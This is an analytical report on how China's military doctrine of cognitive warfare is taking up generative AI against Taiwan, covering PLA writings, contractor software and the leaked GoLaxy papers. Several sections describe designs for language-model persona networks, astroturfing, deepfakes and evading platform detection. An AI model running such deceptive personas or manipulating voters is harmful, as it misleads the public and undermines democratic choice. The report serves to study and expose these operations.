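# How China's cognitive-warfare doctrine is taking up generative AI, with evidence from Taiwan

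## The three warfares and Taiwan's elections

Cognitive warfare is conflict over what people perceive, how they judge it and whether they keep the will to resist. It is waged mostly by non-violent means, such as news stories, rumours, threats, legal notices and fake social media accounts. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had a written doctrine for this kind of conflict since 2003, and Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own, is a constant target. Since the end of 2022, the planners and operators of such campaigns have also had easy access to capable generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. Russia and NATO also write about cognitive warfare, but China makes the better case study because there are ample public records of both its doctrine and its conduct towards Taiwan.

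Those records vary a good deal in strength. An officer's article proposing a network of AI-run accounts is evidence of an idea, and a contractor's brochure is evidence of what the company hopes to sell. Investigators who catch fake accounts posting machine-written text have found a real campaign, but they still do not know whether it changed anyone's mind or vote.

### Public opinion, psychology and law

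In late 2003 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued regulations on the army's "political work", its system of party control, indoctrination and propaganda. According to *The Three Warfares*, a study of the doctrine, the regulations gave the PLA's General Political Department three new offensive wartime tasks: public-opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare. Chinese military writers soon grouped them as the "three warfares". In 2005 the Commission ratified guidelines that brought all three into training and war preparation. The guidelines remain unpublished, so outsiders work from textbooks. Elsa Kania's 2016 China Brief article, *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*, summarises the main ones.

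Public-opinion warfare is the use of media and online platforms to shape what domestic and foreign audiences believe about a conflict. According to the 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, it aims to wear down the opponent's will to fight and keep China's own soldiers and civilians united. *Cognitive Domain Operations*, by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND (2019), recounts reports that Beijing artificially generated social media support for its preferred candidates in Taiwan's local elections of November 2018. It is less clear who carried this out. Unnamed Taiwanese security officials blamed a branch of the PLA, while researchers suggested that party departments and perhaps private contractors were involved.

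Psychological warfare covers measures that weaken an opponent's will or distort its decisions, and intimidation is the most obvious of these. The PLA Air Force, for instance, has used images of its H-6K bombers flying close to Taiwan's mountains as propaganda. The images were reportedly fake, but they can still serve their purpose, which is to make viewers in Taiwan feel that the bombers can come that close.

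Legal warfare is the use of law and legal argument to justify one's own acts and to constrain or delegitimise an opponent. When Puma Shen, a politician known for organising civil defence courses, ran for mayor of Taipei in 2026, Beijing had already labelled him a separatist. It imposed sanctions on him and opened an investigation into his activities, according to Wu's (2026) Associated Press report, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*. Chinese police cannot make arrests in Taipei, so the investigation works mainly by casting an elected politician as a criminal suspect. It also has a psychological side. The 2015 textbook treats the three warfares as an "integrated whole", and real cases seldom fall under only one.

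The PLA's interest in the three warfares owes much to the Gulf War of 1991. In *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective* (2018), Peter Mattis, a specialist on the Chinese party-state, explains that Chinese officers admired the precision bombing but also noticed how the United States had portrayed Iraq as the aggressor, built a coalition that included Arab states, and used psychological operations to urge Iraqi commanders to surrender or retreat. They concluded that armies win or lose partly through preparation in peacetime, which is one reason the doctrine makes little distinction between peace and war.

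Mattis mainly warned analysts, though, against using the three warfares as a guide to China's whole effort to shape opinion abroad. He regarded them as the PLA's way of sorting its own tasks. The PLA is the party's army, and most of the organisations that shape opinion abroad sit elsewhere in the party-state, in bodies such as the Propaganda Department, the United Front Work Department (which cultivates sympathetic people outside the party) and the Ministry of State Security. Kania added that the textbooks are theoretical works that carry the views of particular institutions and should not be taken as official policy. Both points bear on the evidence from Taiwan, where a campaign can match the doctrine closely and still come from a body that does not answer to the PLA.

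### Cognitive domain operations

Since the late 2010s PLA writers have increasingly used a newer term, "cognitive domain operations", for operations that target perception, judgement and will in peace and war. The name comes from dividing the battlefield into three domains: the physical domain, where forces fight; the information domain, where data moves; and the cognitive domain, where people form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 Zeng Huafeng, a leading PLA theorist at the National University of Defense Technology, described the cognitive domain as the space in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values exist. The term for victory in this domain, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga translates as "mind superiority", is modelled on superiority at sea or in the air.

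One of the two main ways the concept extends the three warfares is in its choice of target. Early PLA writing, around 2005, borrowed heavily from American theory and dealt with how commanders think during a battle. During the Arab Spring, protesters used social media to organise against authoritarian governments. Chinese officials believed that Washington was behind such movements and feared one at home. PLA theorists then wrote about defending China's own population and, from about 2016, about influencing other countries' populations in peacetime.

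The other extension is technological and goes well beyond propaganda. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) lists four strands: "reading the brain" (working out what others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing what they think and do), "resembling the brain" (building better computers modelled on the brain) and "strengthening the brain" (improving one's own side's performance). Some of this is speculative. In 2017 Major General He Fuchu forecast that the human brain would become "a new combat space". T.wai (2026), an Italian research institute, finds that PLA writers give the biology of the brain a more central place than NATO's 2025 Chief Scientist report on cognitive warfare does. The NATO report also draws on neuroscience but focuses on the information environment.

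The concept of cognitive domain operations appears unsettled. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga classed these operations under psychological warfare and called the PLA's terminology inconsistent. By 2024 he saw them as an overarching concept, apparently meant to bring the three warfares into an era of AI. Even then, one group of PLA researchers held that the cognitive domain was the new focus of war, but this was not the official view. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* gives a different list of new domains, including space, the deep sea and the polar regions, and the PLA's own dictionary dates from 2011, before the cognitive terminology came into wide use.

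Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to influence operations, puts the doctrine into practice. It is in Fuzhou, a coastal city across the strait from Taiwan, and has historically concentrated on Taiwan.

### What generative AI adds

Generative AI learns patterns from a very large body of existing material and uses them to produce something new. Language models, the kind that produces text, became famous with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Plenty of deception is done without AI, for example by cropping a photograph or putting a false caption under an old video, and researchers call the result a cheap fake.

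In principle, AI mainly saves propagandists labour. People in China and Taiwan both write Mandarin, but they use different scripts, vocabulary and turns of phrase, and readers notice. In 2017 a graduate student at a PLA political institute in Nanjing published what amounted to a playbook for posting on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board that resembles Reddit. It explained how to change mainland sentence structure and vocabulary so that posts would seem local, because they were otherwise "very easy to spot". Someone using that method had to learn Taiwanese usage and apply it post by post. A language model can make the same changes in seconds, at almost no cost, and can also adapt the text into English or Japanese.

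Generative AI also makes it easier to vary material. Operators of older fake-account networks often pasted one message across many accounts, and investigators could find the network by searching for the repeated wording. A language model can write the same message five hundred ways. A persona, an invented online identity presented as a real person, needs a face. If the operator steals a photograph, an image search may turn up the original, but a generated face has no original to find. Voice cloning lets a forger fake a politician's speech without hiring an impressionist.

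In testimony to a US congressional commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga summed up the benefits of generative AI as more authenticity and scale at a lower cost, with less risk of detection. He quoted earlier RAND work that located the advance "in the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". Social media had already let Beijing choose its audiences, and generative AI could let it write differently for each one.

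Generative AI does not supply an audience. A new account starts without followers, however fluent its posts, and a false video has to reach people who are disposed to believe it. In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw some adoption of generative AI among Chinese party and state actors. He judged the PLA capable of using it for influence operations but had no direct evidence that it was doing so. That December, the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, as summarised by Defense One (2024), described AI-driven tools that automate messages tailored to exploit divisions in a society.

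### Taiwan's parties and Beijing

The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and the defeated government of the Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, retreated to Taiwan under its old name, the Republic of China. The People's Republic has never governed the island. Taiwan has its own armed forces and currency, and its voters have directly elected their president since 1996. Beijing nonetheless claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Its ships and aircraft regularly cross the boundaries around the island, one of many forms of pressure that stop short of an attack. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* (2025) covers a Pentagon assessment that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) also rehearsed parts of an invasion in 2024,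 including strikes on sea and land targets and the blocking of ports.

Taiwan's parties differ most sharply over how to deal with this. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in power since 2016, holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign country, that neither side of the strait is subordinate to the other, and that only Taiwan's people may decide its future. Beijing calls DPP leaders separatists and refuses official contact with DPP governments. The KMT favours closer ties with China, opposes formal independence, and accepts a formula under which both sides belong to "one China" but may differ on what that means. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which Ko Wen-je founded in 2019 while mayor of Taipei, campaigned in 2024 as an alternative to both, favouring strong defence and renewed talks with Beijing.

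Beijing therefore has a preference, and most of the campaigns that investigators link to China attack the DPP. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a KMT supporter who mocks the president online may repeat the same line as a Chinese-run account without any connection to it. Many official findings on Chinese interference also come from the National Security Bureau (NSB), Taiwan's main intelligence agency, which serves under a DPP president. Its findings may well be right, but they are more convincing when independent groups can check the underlying data.

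### The votes of January 2024 and November 2026

Taiwan elects its president in a single round, and the candidate with the most votes wins. On 13 January 2024 the DPP's Lai Ching-te, then vice-president, won with about 40 per cent, ahead of Hou Yu-ih of the KMT with about 33 per cent and Ko Wen-je with about 26. The DPP became the first party to win three presidential terms in a row since direct elections began, but it lost its majority in the legislature the same day.

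The local elections of 28 November 2026 were much larger. Voters filled 11,051 posts, and about 19.65 million people were eligible to vote, according to Focus Taiwan's *CEC announces Nov. 28 election of 11,051 local officials* (2026). Most attention went to the 22 cities and counties. Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026) shows their mayors and magistrates divided as follows.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
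|---|---|---|
| KMT | 14 | 11 |
| DPP | 5 | 10 |
| TPP | 1 | 0 |
| Independents | 2 | 1 |

The KMT kept the three big northern cities of Taipei, New Taipei and Taoyuan. In Taipei the incumbent, Chiang Wan-an, beat Puma Shen by 53.7 per cent to 45.7. The DPP took six places from the KMT, including the large central city of Taichung, but lost the Penghu islands to the KMT. The DPP won 48.0 per cent of the island-wide vote to the KMT's 46.9. It led that count for the first time since 2014, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan's ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026) had projected on election night.

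Both parties had reason to be pleased with the results. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026), judged that the DPP was now in the stronger position for the 2028 presidential race. Other analysts, in The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026), cautioned that local elections do not reliably predict presidential ones. Local concerns such as social welfare dominated these elections, and relations with China mattered less than they do in presidential elections.

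The Central Election Commission confirmed all 22 winners on 4 December, but courts ordered recounts in Hualien, where 357 votes separated the leading candidates, and in Yunlin, where the gap was 173. With margins this small, an influence campaign would need to sway very few voters to change the winner, although we cannot tell from the count alone whether that happened.

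## What Chinese military writers want generative AI to do

A campaign to sway a few hundred voters in a county like Yunlin needs messages that sound local and accounts that post them at the right moment. PLA researchers have been designing software for this kind of work since at least 2016, and within months of ChatGPT's release some were writing about what it could add. Their articles describe in detail what they want the technology to do. It is harder to tell how much of this has become policy, because the PLA publishes a great deal and most of it is not binding.

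### Which texts carry authority

Chinese military writing has a rough order of rank, with the most binding texts at the top of this table.

| Kind of text | Examples | Does it discuss generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations and guidelines | Political work regulations (2003), three warfares guidelines (2005) | No, too old |
| Reference and teaching works | PLA dictionary (2011), *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) | No, too old |
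| Essays in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper | Hu Xiaofeng on ChatGPT (March 2023) | Yes |
| Journal articles by officers, academics and engineers | *Military Digest*, *National Defense Technology* | Yes |

Commanders must obey regulations, and officers study the teaching works. All of these texts predate ChatGPT, so none could give the new language models a role. Even the older cognitive vocabulary is missing from the dictionary, though Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects the next edition to include it. Unpublished doctrine may still address the models, since the 2005 guidelines remain secret and a newer set could exist without outsiders knowing.

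*PLA Daily* does not print arguments that the army finds unacceptable, so its essays carry some weight. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, reviewed those published up to May 2023 and found that the writers disagreed about generative AI. On 4 April Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan called the technology's rapid spread "the general trend of cognitive warfare in the future". Ten days later Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe wrote that its full military use seemed "relatively far away".

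Journal articles express only their authors' views, and counting them exaggerates the interest in generative AI because authors reuse their text. In June 2023, Chen Changxiao and three colleagues argued in *Military Digest* that ChatGPT would make offensive operations in the cognitive domain more covert. Soon afterwards, the same text appeared in *Political Work Journal* under two of their names. *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future's study of how the PLA might use generative AI in intelligence work, cautions that articles, patents and purchasing records do not necessarily represent official policy. They show how people inside the system think. The 2023 articles prove that PLA writers are allowed to advocate generative AI for influence operations in print, and that several do, but not that anyone has ordered its use.

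### From an order to an adjustment

The fullest design comes from Li Bicheng, a professor at Huaqiao University who worked in PLA research institutions until 2016. He still writes papers with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love* (2024), a 183-page study of his career, funding and plans by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, dates China's early experiments with manipulating foreign social media to 2017 and 2018. Li was already calling for the PLA to get better at "online information deception" in 2016.

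In 2019 Li published a design with a researcher from Base 311, the influence unit in Fuzhou, shortly after Taiwan accused the PLA of interfering in its 2018 elections. He complained that existing fake posts were mechanical, written "without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences", and that platforms easily spotted and deleted them. He wanted a network of software-run personas realistic enough to imitate a public consensus, a technique that researchers call astroturfing.

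Li's process starts when a command centre sends the system its current picture of online opinion and instructions on the line to push. An invented example would be an order to turn Taiwanese parents against longer military service.

The operators have to find those parents and learn what moves them. In 2018 researchers at Base 311 asked for software that would use big data to track changes in mood on social platforms. Chen Changxiao and his colleagues wanted to target individuals. They thought ChatGPT could analyse people's preferences using "personalized user portraits", which would allow what they called "precision cognitive attacks". They thought it could also sort a crowd into small groups and feed each one material that cut it off from mainstream opinion. The posts shown to parents who feared for a son's safety would then differ from those shown to parents who resented his losing a year's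 wages.

Next, the system picks a text model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the order, and uses it to write posts with the traits of a particular character, perhaps an anxious mother or a retired sergeant.

The AI also has to decide when and where to post. Li wanted each agent, a program that runs accounts on its own, to change its timing and methods as online opinion shifted and to post in keeping with its character's habits. In a 2018 article that reads like a manual for manipulating Facebook, two other Base 311 researchers advised operators to join an existing community, chat about harmless subjects without drawing attention, and wait for the right moment to bring in politics.

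Li's agents amplify a message by coordinating several accounts to take up the same theme, which makes it look popular. Other writers prefer volume. In 2022, Long Yameng and Zhou Yang urged the PLA to use social bots (automated accounts) for "information bombing" that would flood an enemy's social network. This conflicts with the patient approach. An account that has spent a year discussing school lunches loses its value once it is used this way, because sudden coordinated posting exposes the network.

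In the final step, as Marcellino and colleagues describe it, the system gauges the reaction from online opinion and adjusts. Posts and comments are easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to how someone will vote, and a system that floods a forum may end up measuring its own posts.

### The step that changes

Generative AI applies most directly to the writing in Li's plan, which is the part Marcellino and colleagues match it to first. They add that a language model able to plan and revise its own actions might also take over the timing, delivery and coordination. Li had sketched the whole process by 2019, but he lacked a way to produce convincing text in bulk. In January 2023 he was still trying to make machine-written posts express emotion better, using an adapted version of BERT, an older Google language model.

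Some Chinese engineers were more interested in bots that could hold conversations. In April 2023, Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors wrote that they expected bots built on ChatGPT to answer other users, keep up long exchanges and hold a steady personality and political position. They wrote that such bots could "become invisible on the Internet" and would be more influential than accounts run by people. One of the three is a leading researcher at the 28th Research Institute of the China Electronics Technology Group, which provides command systems to the PLA, so the forecast came from people close to the army's own software. A bot that can argue back would be an advance on one that only posts. But Taiwanese users who enjoy testing strangers could test it too, and Marcellino and colleagues accept that long exchanges may give a bot away.

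Chen Changxiao and his colleagues foresaw a public chatbot that would reach all parts of society and slowly change how its users reason, without any need for fake accounts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author who called for China to build a biased model for foreigners, but he pointed out that Chinese censorship rules would push the country's public models towards the party's views anyway.

Other writers focused on political leaders. Zhang Guangsheng wrote in July 2023 that generative AI could forge a politician's face, voice and emotions. This builds on an idea PLA researchers have written about since at least 2005, "synthetic information", which is fake material built from a core of genuine information. They have suggested, for example, a video in which an enemy leader gives false orders to the troops. PLA writers call destroying a leader's reputation "public opinion decapitation" and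 regard it as a tactic the United States used in the wars in Iraq and Libya.

### Too few people who can pass as locals

The plans are meant to address a shortage that PLA researchers regularly complain about: the army has too few people who are good at foreign languages and understand other societies. In their 2024 report on China's military, Pentagon officials discussed this shortage and suggested that generative AI offered a technical way around it (quoted in DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025).

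Ordinary translation software could already translate plain wording, but Marcellino and colleagues think the deeper problem is cultural and that Chinese censorship has made it worse. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites inside China, also keeps the state's own propagandists from getting to know the people they have to imitate.

Operators targeting Taiwan need no translator, but the mainland's simplified characters still exposed some earlier campaigns. A few sample posts in the prompt can correct much of this. An operator could also fine-tune a model (train it further) on posts from Taiwanese social media, which Marcellino and colleagues consider well within Beijing's reach. Data may be harder to get inside the army. PLA specialists in information warfare have complained that the army's institutions do not share their data.

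From this, the RAND team forecast that China's mix of tactics against Taiwan would change, with astroturfing growing dramatically. Beijing would have less reason to pay Taiwanese influencers, whose sudden praise for China sometimes gave them away, and less use for crude cheap fakes. Forgers could also imitate a specific person's writing, where Beijing would once have had to pressure that person into making a statement. These were American expectations from 2023 and are not evidence of Chinese plans.

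How much generative AI helps depends on whether a lack of skilled labour held earlier campaigns back, and Marcellino and colleagues say they do not know how much it did. A language model that writes better Taiwanese Mandarin would solve the problem if Taiwanese readers rejected posts because they recognised them as coming from the mainland, but not if they rejected them because they disliked the idea of unification.

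Some in the PLA increasingly expect that AI translation and deepfakes could give China a large enough edge to win without physical combat, according to The Diplomat's *China's Chilling Cognitive Warfare Plans* (2024). According to the same commentary, technical limits still make victory through the cognitive domain alone unlikely.

### Doubts in the Chinese writing

Hu Xiaofeng, one of the PLA's best-known researchers, warned *PLA Daily* readers in March 2023 against both underestimating and overestimating generative AI. He worried about the training data, whether people would trust the models, and how opaque the models are. But he also called military use inevitable and mentioned fake news, fake emails and the imitation of a person's style. Shen and Shu had similar worries, as well as ethical ones, and thought full use was some way off.

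A May 2023 *PLA Daily* essay on science fiction raised a problem more relevant to propagandists, which is that language models invent facts and struggle with puns, historical allusions and cultural symbols. Posts on Taiwanese forums are full of such wordplay and references, so a model with this weakness would fail to make a persona sound local. However, language models have improved a great deal since the essay appeared.

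Technical lag was another early concern. Zhou Zhongyuan and his co-authors reported that Chinese experts put companies such as Baidu and ByteDance two to three years behind ChatGPT, with military suppliers further back. That estimate is now outdated. Pentagon officials wrote in their December 2025 report that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap during 2024. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had also argued that the PLA did not need the best models, since the original ChatGPT would have met its basic needs.

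Political control is a harder problem to solve. Chinese experts noticed that ChatGPT answered "China" when they asked where COVID-19 came from. An army-run system that publishes thousands of posts without human review might eventually produce something equally unwelcome. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that officials may avoid generative AI for fear of a backlash from their own side, or may spend time and money on politically compliant models that perform worse.

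Even covert Chinese campaigns abroad tend to keep to narratives that are acceptable at home. A persona posing as a disillusioned DPP voter would be more believable if it called Taiwan a country, but its operator would then be spreading a claim that the Chinese Communist Party forbids. It is unclear whether the party would allow this to make a disguise more convincing, and its decision may matter more to such campaigns than the quality of the model.

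PLA writers also fear generative AI's influence on China's own public. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan warned that ChatGPT's American makers had biased it towards Western political values, and that this bias would influence Chinese users without their noticing. Zhang Guangsheng described an American "influence machine" that would combine machine-written content with personalised targeting to subvert other countries from within. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA researchers widely believed the US government was building such tools or had already deployed them.

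Much of the Chinese military writing on generative AI is about what the United States might do to China, so a detailed account of AI-driven manipulation may describe a threat the writers fear rather than a plan. But that fear is also used to justify China's own operations. Long and Zhou presented their call for information bombing as a reply to Western smears, and Chinese officials regard operations against foreign "subversion" as defensive. Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns against treating the defensive tone as evidence of innocence.

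### Built into planning, or still an aspiration

Analysts writing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about how far this has gone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) makes the bolder claim that the PLA is building AI into all three warfares to automate disinformation, manipulate social media on a large scale and produce deepfakes. It says the PLA is also building AI into war games, prediction and command, because it has not fought a major war since 1979, against Vietnam, and hopes that simulation can substitute for experience.

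The claim that matters most for Taiwan, that China already uses machine learning to make personalised propaganda for Taiwanese audiences, has the weakest evidence. The institute cites only unnamed "reports". Its more useful argument is that officers tell their superiors what they want to hear, so an AI system trained on their reports would produce flattering forecasts. That would harm a propaganda campaign as well as an invasion plan, since Li's system can adjust only if someone admits that a message has failed.

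The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, gives firmer support for a narrower claim. It judges that Beijing "almost certainly" treats cognitive domain operations as a key component of its pressure on Taiwan, and it lists psychological and influence operations among the duties of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The passage that DefenseScoop quotes describes language models as useful for writing code in cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and tailoring synthetic content for influence operations. The report adds that military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing companies and universities into defence work, gives the PLA a way to adopt the latest commercial models.

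This evidence shows that the PLA has the motive and means to use generative AI in cognitive warfare, but not that it has done so. The AI-made propaganda that the Department of War describes came from Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts with links to China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, and it concerned Europe, Japan and the Philippines. The department does not mention AI in its passage on accounts that posed as Taiwanese citizens during the PLA's 2024 exercises.

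Koichiro Takagi is more sceptical. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026), he examines whether the PLA has given AI a settled place in its doctrine and operational planning. He analysed military-theory essays in *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024 and found AI throughout, but mostly in practical jobs such as tracking the battlefield, helping commanders to decide and operating unmanned weapons. The essays on cognitive domain operations dealt mainly with mass persuasion. He considers the grander ideas, such as intimidating an enemy's senior leaders or directly manipulating their decisions, largely theoretical.

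Newspaper essays are an imperfect guide to covert work, since an army planning to run fake accounts might write about drones instead. But secrecy cannot fully explain the essays' choice of topics, because PLA authors have openly discussed bots, forged videos and the infiltration of Facebook groups in journals. A stronger reason for caution is that the essays stop in 2024, and this field can change a lot in two years.

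Other evidence supports Takagi's view. In early 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga noticed that researchers in the Strategic Support Force had published relatively little on generative AI, though that branch then ran Base 311 and would probably have supported any such programme. The PLA dissolved the branch later that year, and Pentagon officials think its cyber and other non-kinetic forces are probably still adjusting to the reorganisation. *PLA Daily* writers are most enthusiastic about AI in fields such as unmanned systems, but the same officials judged the AI features that Chinese firms advertised with those systems in 2024 to be either promises or modest existing abilities.

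A US intelligence official quoted in The Washington Times (2024) called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". However, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* records PLA requests to buy technology for generating and detecting deepfakes, so the interest extends beyond military writers.

Much of the disagreement is about what "built in" means. Generative AI is already part of the PLA's preparations for influence operations in the sense that the army funds researchers, shops for tools and lets its officers argue for them. But no publicly known regulation or training standard sets out when and how a unit should use it for persuasion. There is a stronger case that it has a settled place in decision support. A propaganda office could start using a chatbot without waiting for the army's research and purchasing or for formal rules. The clearest public sign of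 a change in doctrine would be a new PLA dictionary, or a new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, that gave generative AI a task in cognitive domain operations.

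## How contractors turn the doctrine into products

A PLA unit that wants to run fake accounts can buy the software without waiting for a new dictionary or training standard. Chinese companies already sell programs that monitor social media, identify influential users, draft comments and post them through accounts the customer controls. Together, these programs do most of what Li Bicheng wanted his system to do. The companies first developed much of this software for Chinese officials worried about domestic criticism, and later adapted it for foreign platforms.

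The most detailed evidence is 399 leaked pages of sales pitches and planning papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that built a large database on Taiwan and planned a set of personas to talk to people there.

### A market that began at home

Chinese officials can ruin their careers by letting an online scandal grow. The Communist Party treats a wave of public anger, which it calls a "public opinion incident", as a failure of government and a possible threat to its rule. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study (Ohlberg 2026), traces a large commercial industry to the fear of such incidents. GoLaxy was part of that industry by 2009, when it advertised a monitoring system to governments and companies. Its example was the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder poisoned babies across China.

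The industry grew after 2016, when the central government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices bought monitoring services. With so many separate buyers, there is room for many sellers, and no company dominates. Some, such as Beijing TRS Information Technology, are publicly traded. Others belong to state media groups or grew out of research institutes.

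Officials also want to steer the discussion, and on Chinese platforms they can have posts deleted or send in commentators to change the subject. Chinese internet users call these commentators the "50-Cent Party", after the fee they supposedly earn per post, although many are government employees or volunteers. Companies sell software for supervising them. Army Dog, a product of the Beijing firm Zhongke Dianji, lets a manager assign tasks, hand out talking points, decide when and where comments appear, and track the results. A similar product from Beijing Wisdom Star mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. These systems, which the sellers call "smart", mostly manage people, though they also automate some writing and posting.

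These customers were interested in foreign platforms partly for the same domestic reason. Chinese citizens and emigrants use them, and a scandal that censors have suppressed at home can continue there. Ohlberg found that even officials in small cities with little foreign contact now want suppliers who can monitor Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts on it. Military and state security units aim instead to influence foreigners, but they can use much the same tools.

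The tools work less well abroad. A customer in China can combine commentators with censorship, but GoLaxy cannot order Facebook to delete a post. Western platforms also look harder for coordinated fake accounts, so the sellers have to avoid detection, which they rarely need to do at home.

### What the army asks companies to build

China's state-owned defence groups have struggled to develop AI, which is one reason the PLA looks to commercial firms. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests from 2023 and 2024, which the PLA had published openly to attract companies, especially new suppliers. Many of the requests concern ships, satellites and targeting, but some deal with persuasion and deception.

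One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system". The supplier would gather video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", which operators could search by keyword or by describing an object or a behaviour. They could swap a face or head from the library into an existing video, or generate a whole scene with pictures and voices. Because the library would already exist, they would not have to look for footage during a crisis.

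The PLA also asked for a deepfake detector with four detection models and three sets of test data. It would be useful for defense, but forgers could also use it to test whether their own fakes would be detected.

Other requests concerned choosing targets and planning campaigns. One was for a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the targets in depth. Another was for a simulator of online communities, to show operators how a story spreads and how opinion shifts. A separate request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, the only place that CSET connects with a deepfake request.

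Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and the deadlines were often three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Such terms also suit a company that can adapt a product it already sells. The latest requests date from December 2024, so a supplier that met such a deadline would have delivered by mid-2025. But the requests alone do not show who won the contracts or whether the products worked. Other researchers also cannot easily check CSET's reading, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld its references to individual documents, which it considers sensitive.

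The companies also disclose some of their partners and customers. TRS names the Ministry of State Security and several defence units as customers, though it is unclear whether they use its system for managing commentators. Eefung, a firm in Hunan, has a joint data-processing centre with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Anting, in Heilongjiang, works with the Harbin Institute of Technology on autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X. Military and intelligence bodies rarely disclose the details of such purchases, so the GoLaxy leak was unusual.

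### The leak

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first took them for spam, then pasted sections into a language model and saw that they described a system for changing people's views. Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan, was sceptical until he studied them. The source appears to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (August 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

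A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, and Ohlberg notes that the company's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist, is an investor. GoLaxy presents itself as a private data company, and told The New York Times that it was "purely independent" and had no affiliation with any government body.

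### From monitoring to posting

The main product in the papers is GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System, which is unrelated to the camera company. GoLaxy's staff apparently wrote the pitch for the Academy's leaders. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group, that divides the system into four stages.

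| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Posts and news from Chinese and foreign platforms | The day's political events, how widely each story is spreading, and the leanings of major outlets and accounts |
| Target selection | Accounts, plus files on people and organisations | A short list of people worth influencing or answering |
| Content generation | Drafts, source material and a target audience | Several versions of a text in different styles, and longer articles |
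| Distribution | Finished text and hundreds of fake accounts | Posts, comments and reposts, run from one dashboard |

GoLaxy collects tens of millions of items from Weibo (a Chinese platform similar to X), 1.8 million articles a day from the messaging app WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook, according to the New York Times. The Facebook figure is surprisingly low for a company interested in Taiwan, where Facebook is far more popular than X.

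The papers include a finished weekly report on Taiwanese online opinion for 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. GoLaxy tracked 634,448 posts and replies for it, about 90,000 a day. Its analysts compared the three parties' messages and marked sudden jumps in coverage of Ko Wen-je, Hou Yu-ih and Hou's running mate, Jaw Shaw-kang. They also assessed how the DPP was using an old dispute over a trade agreement with China to shape opinion. According to the Taipei Times (2026), they paid particular attention to attacks on Jaw and on Ko's running mate, Cynthia Wu, and to how these exchanges swayed voters. A campaign consultant could write a similar report for a candidate, but GoLaxy's known customers include Chinese military and party bodies.

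GoLaxy's staff described how they selected targets in Hong Kong. Around the time of the 2020 national security law, which Beijing used to suppress dissent, they filtered 180,000 Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 key participants and more than 100 opinion leaders. That left less than 2% of the accounts, few enough for a small team to study one by one.

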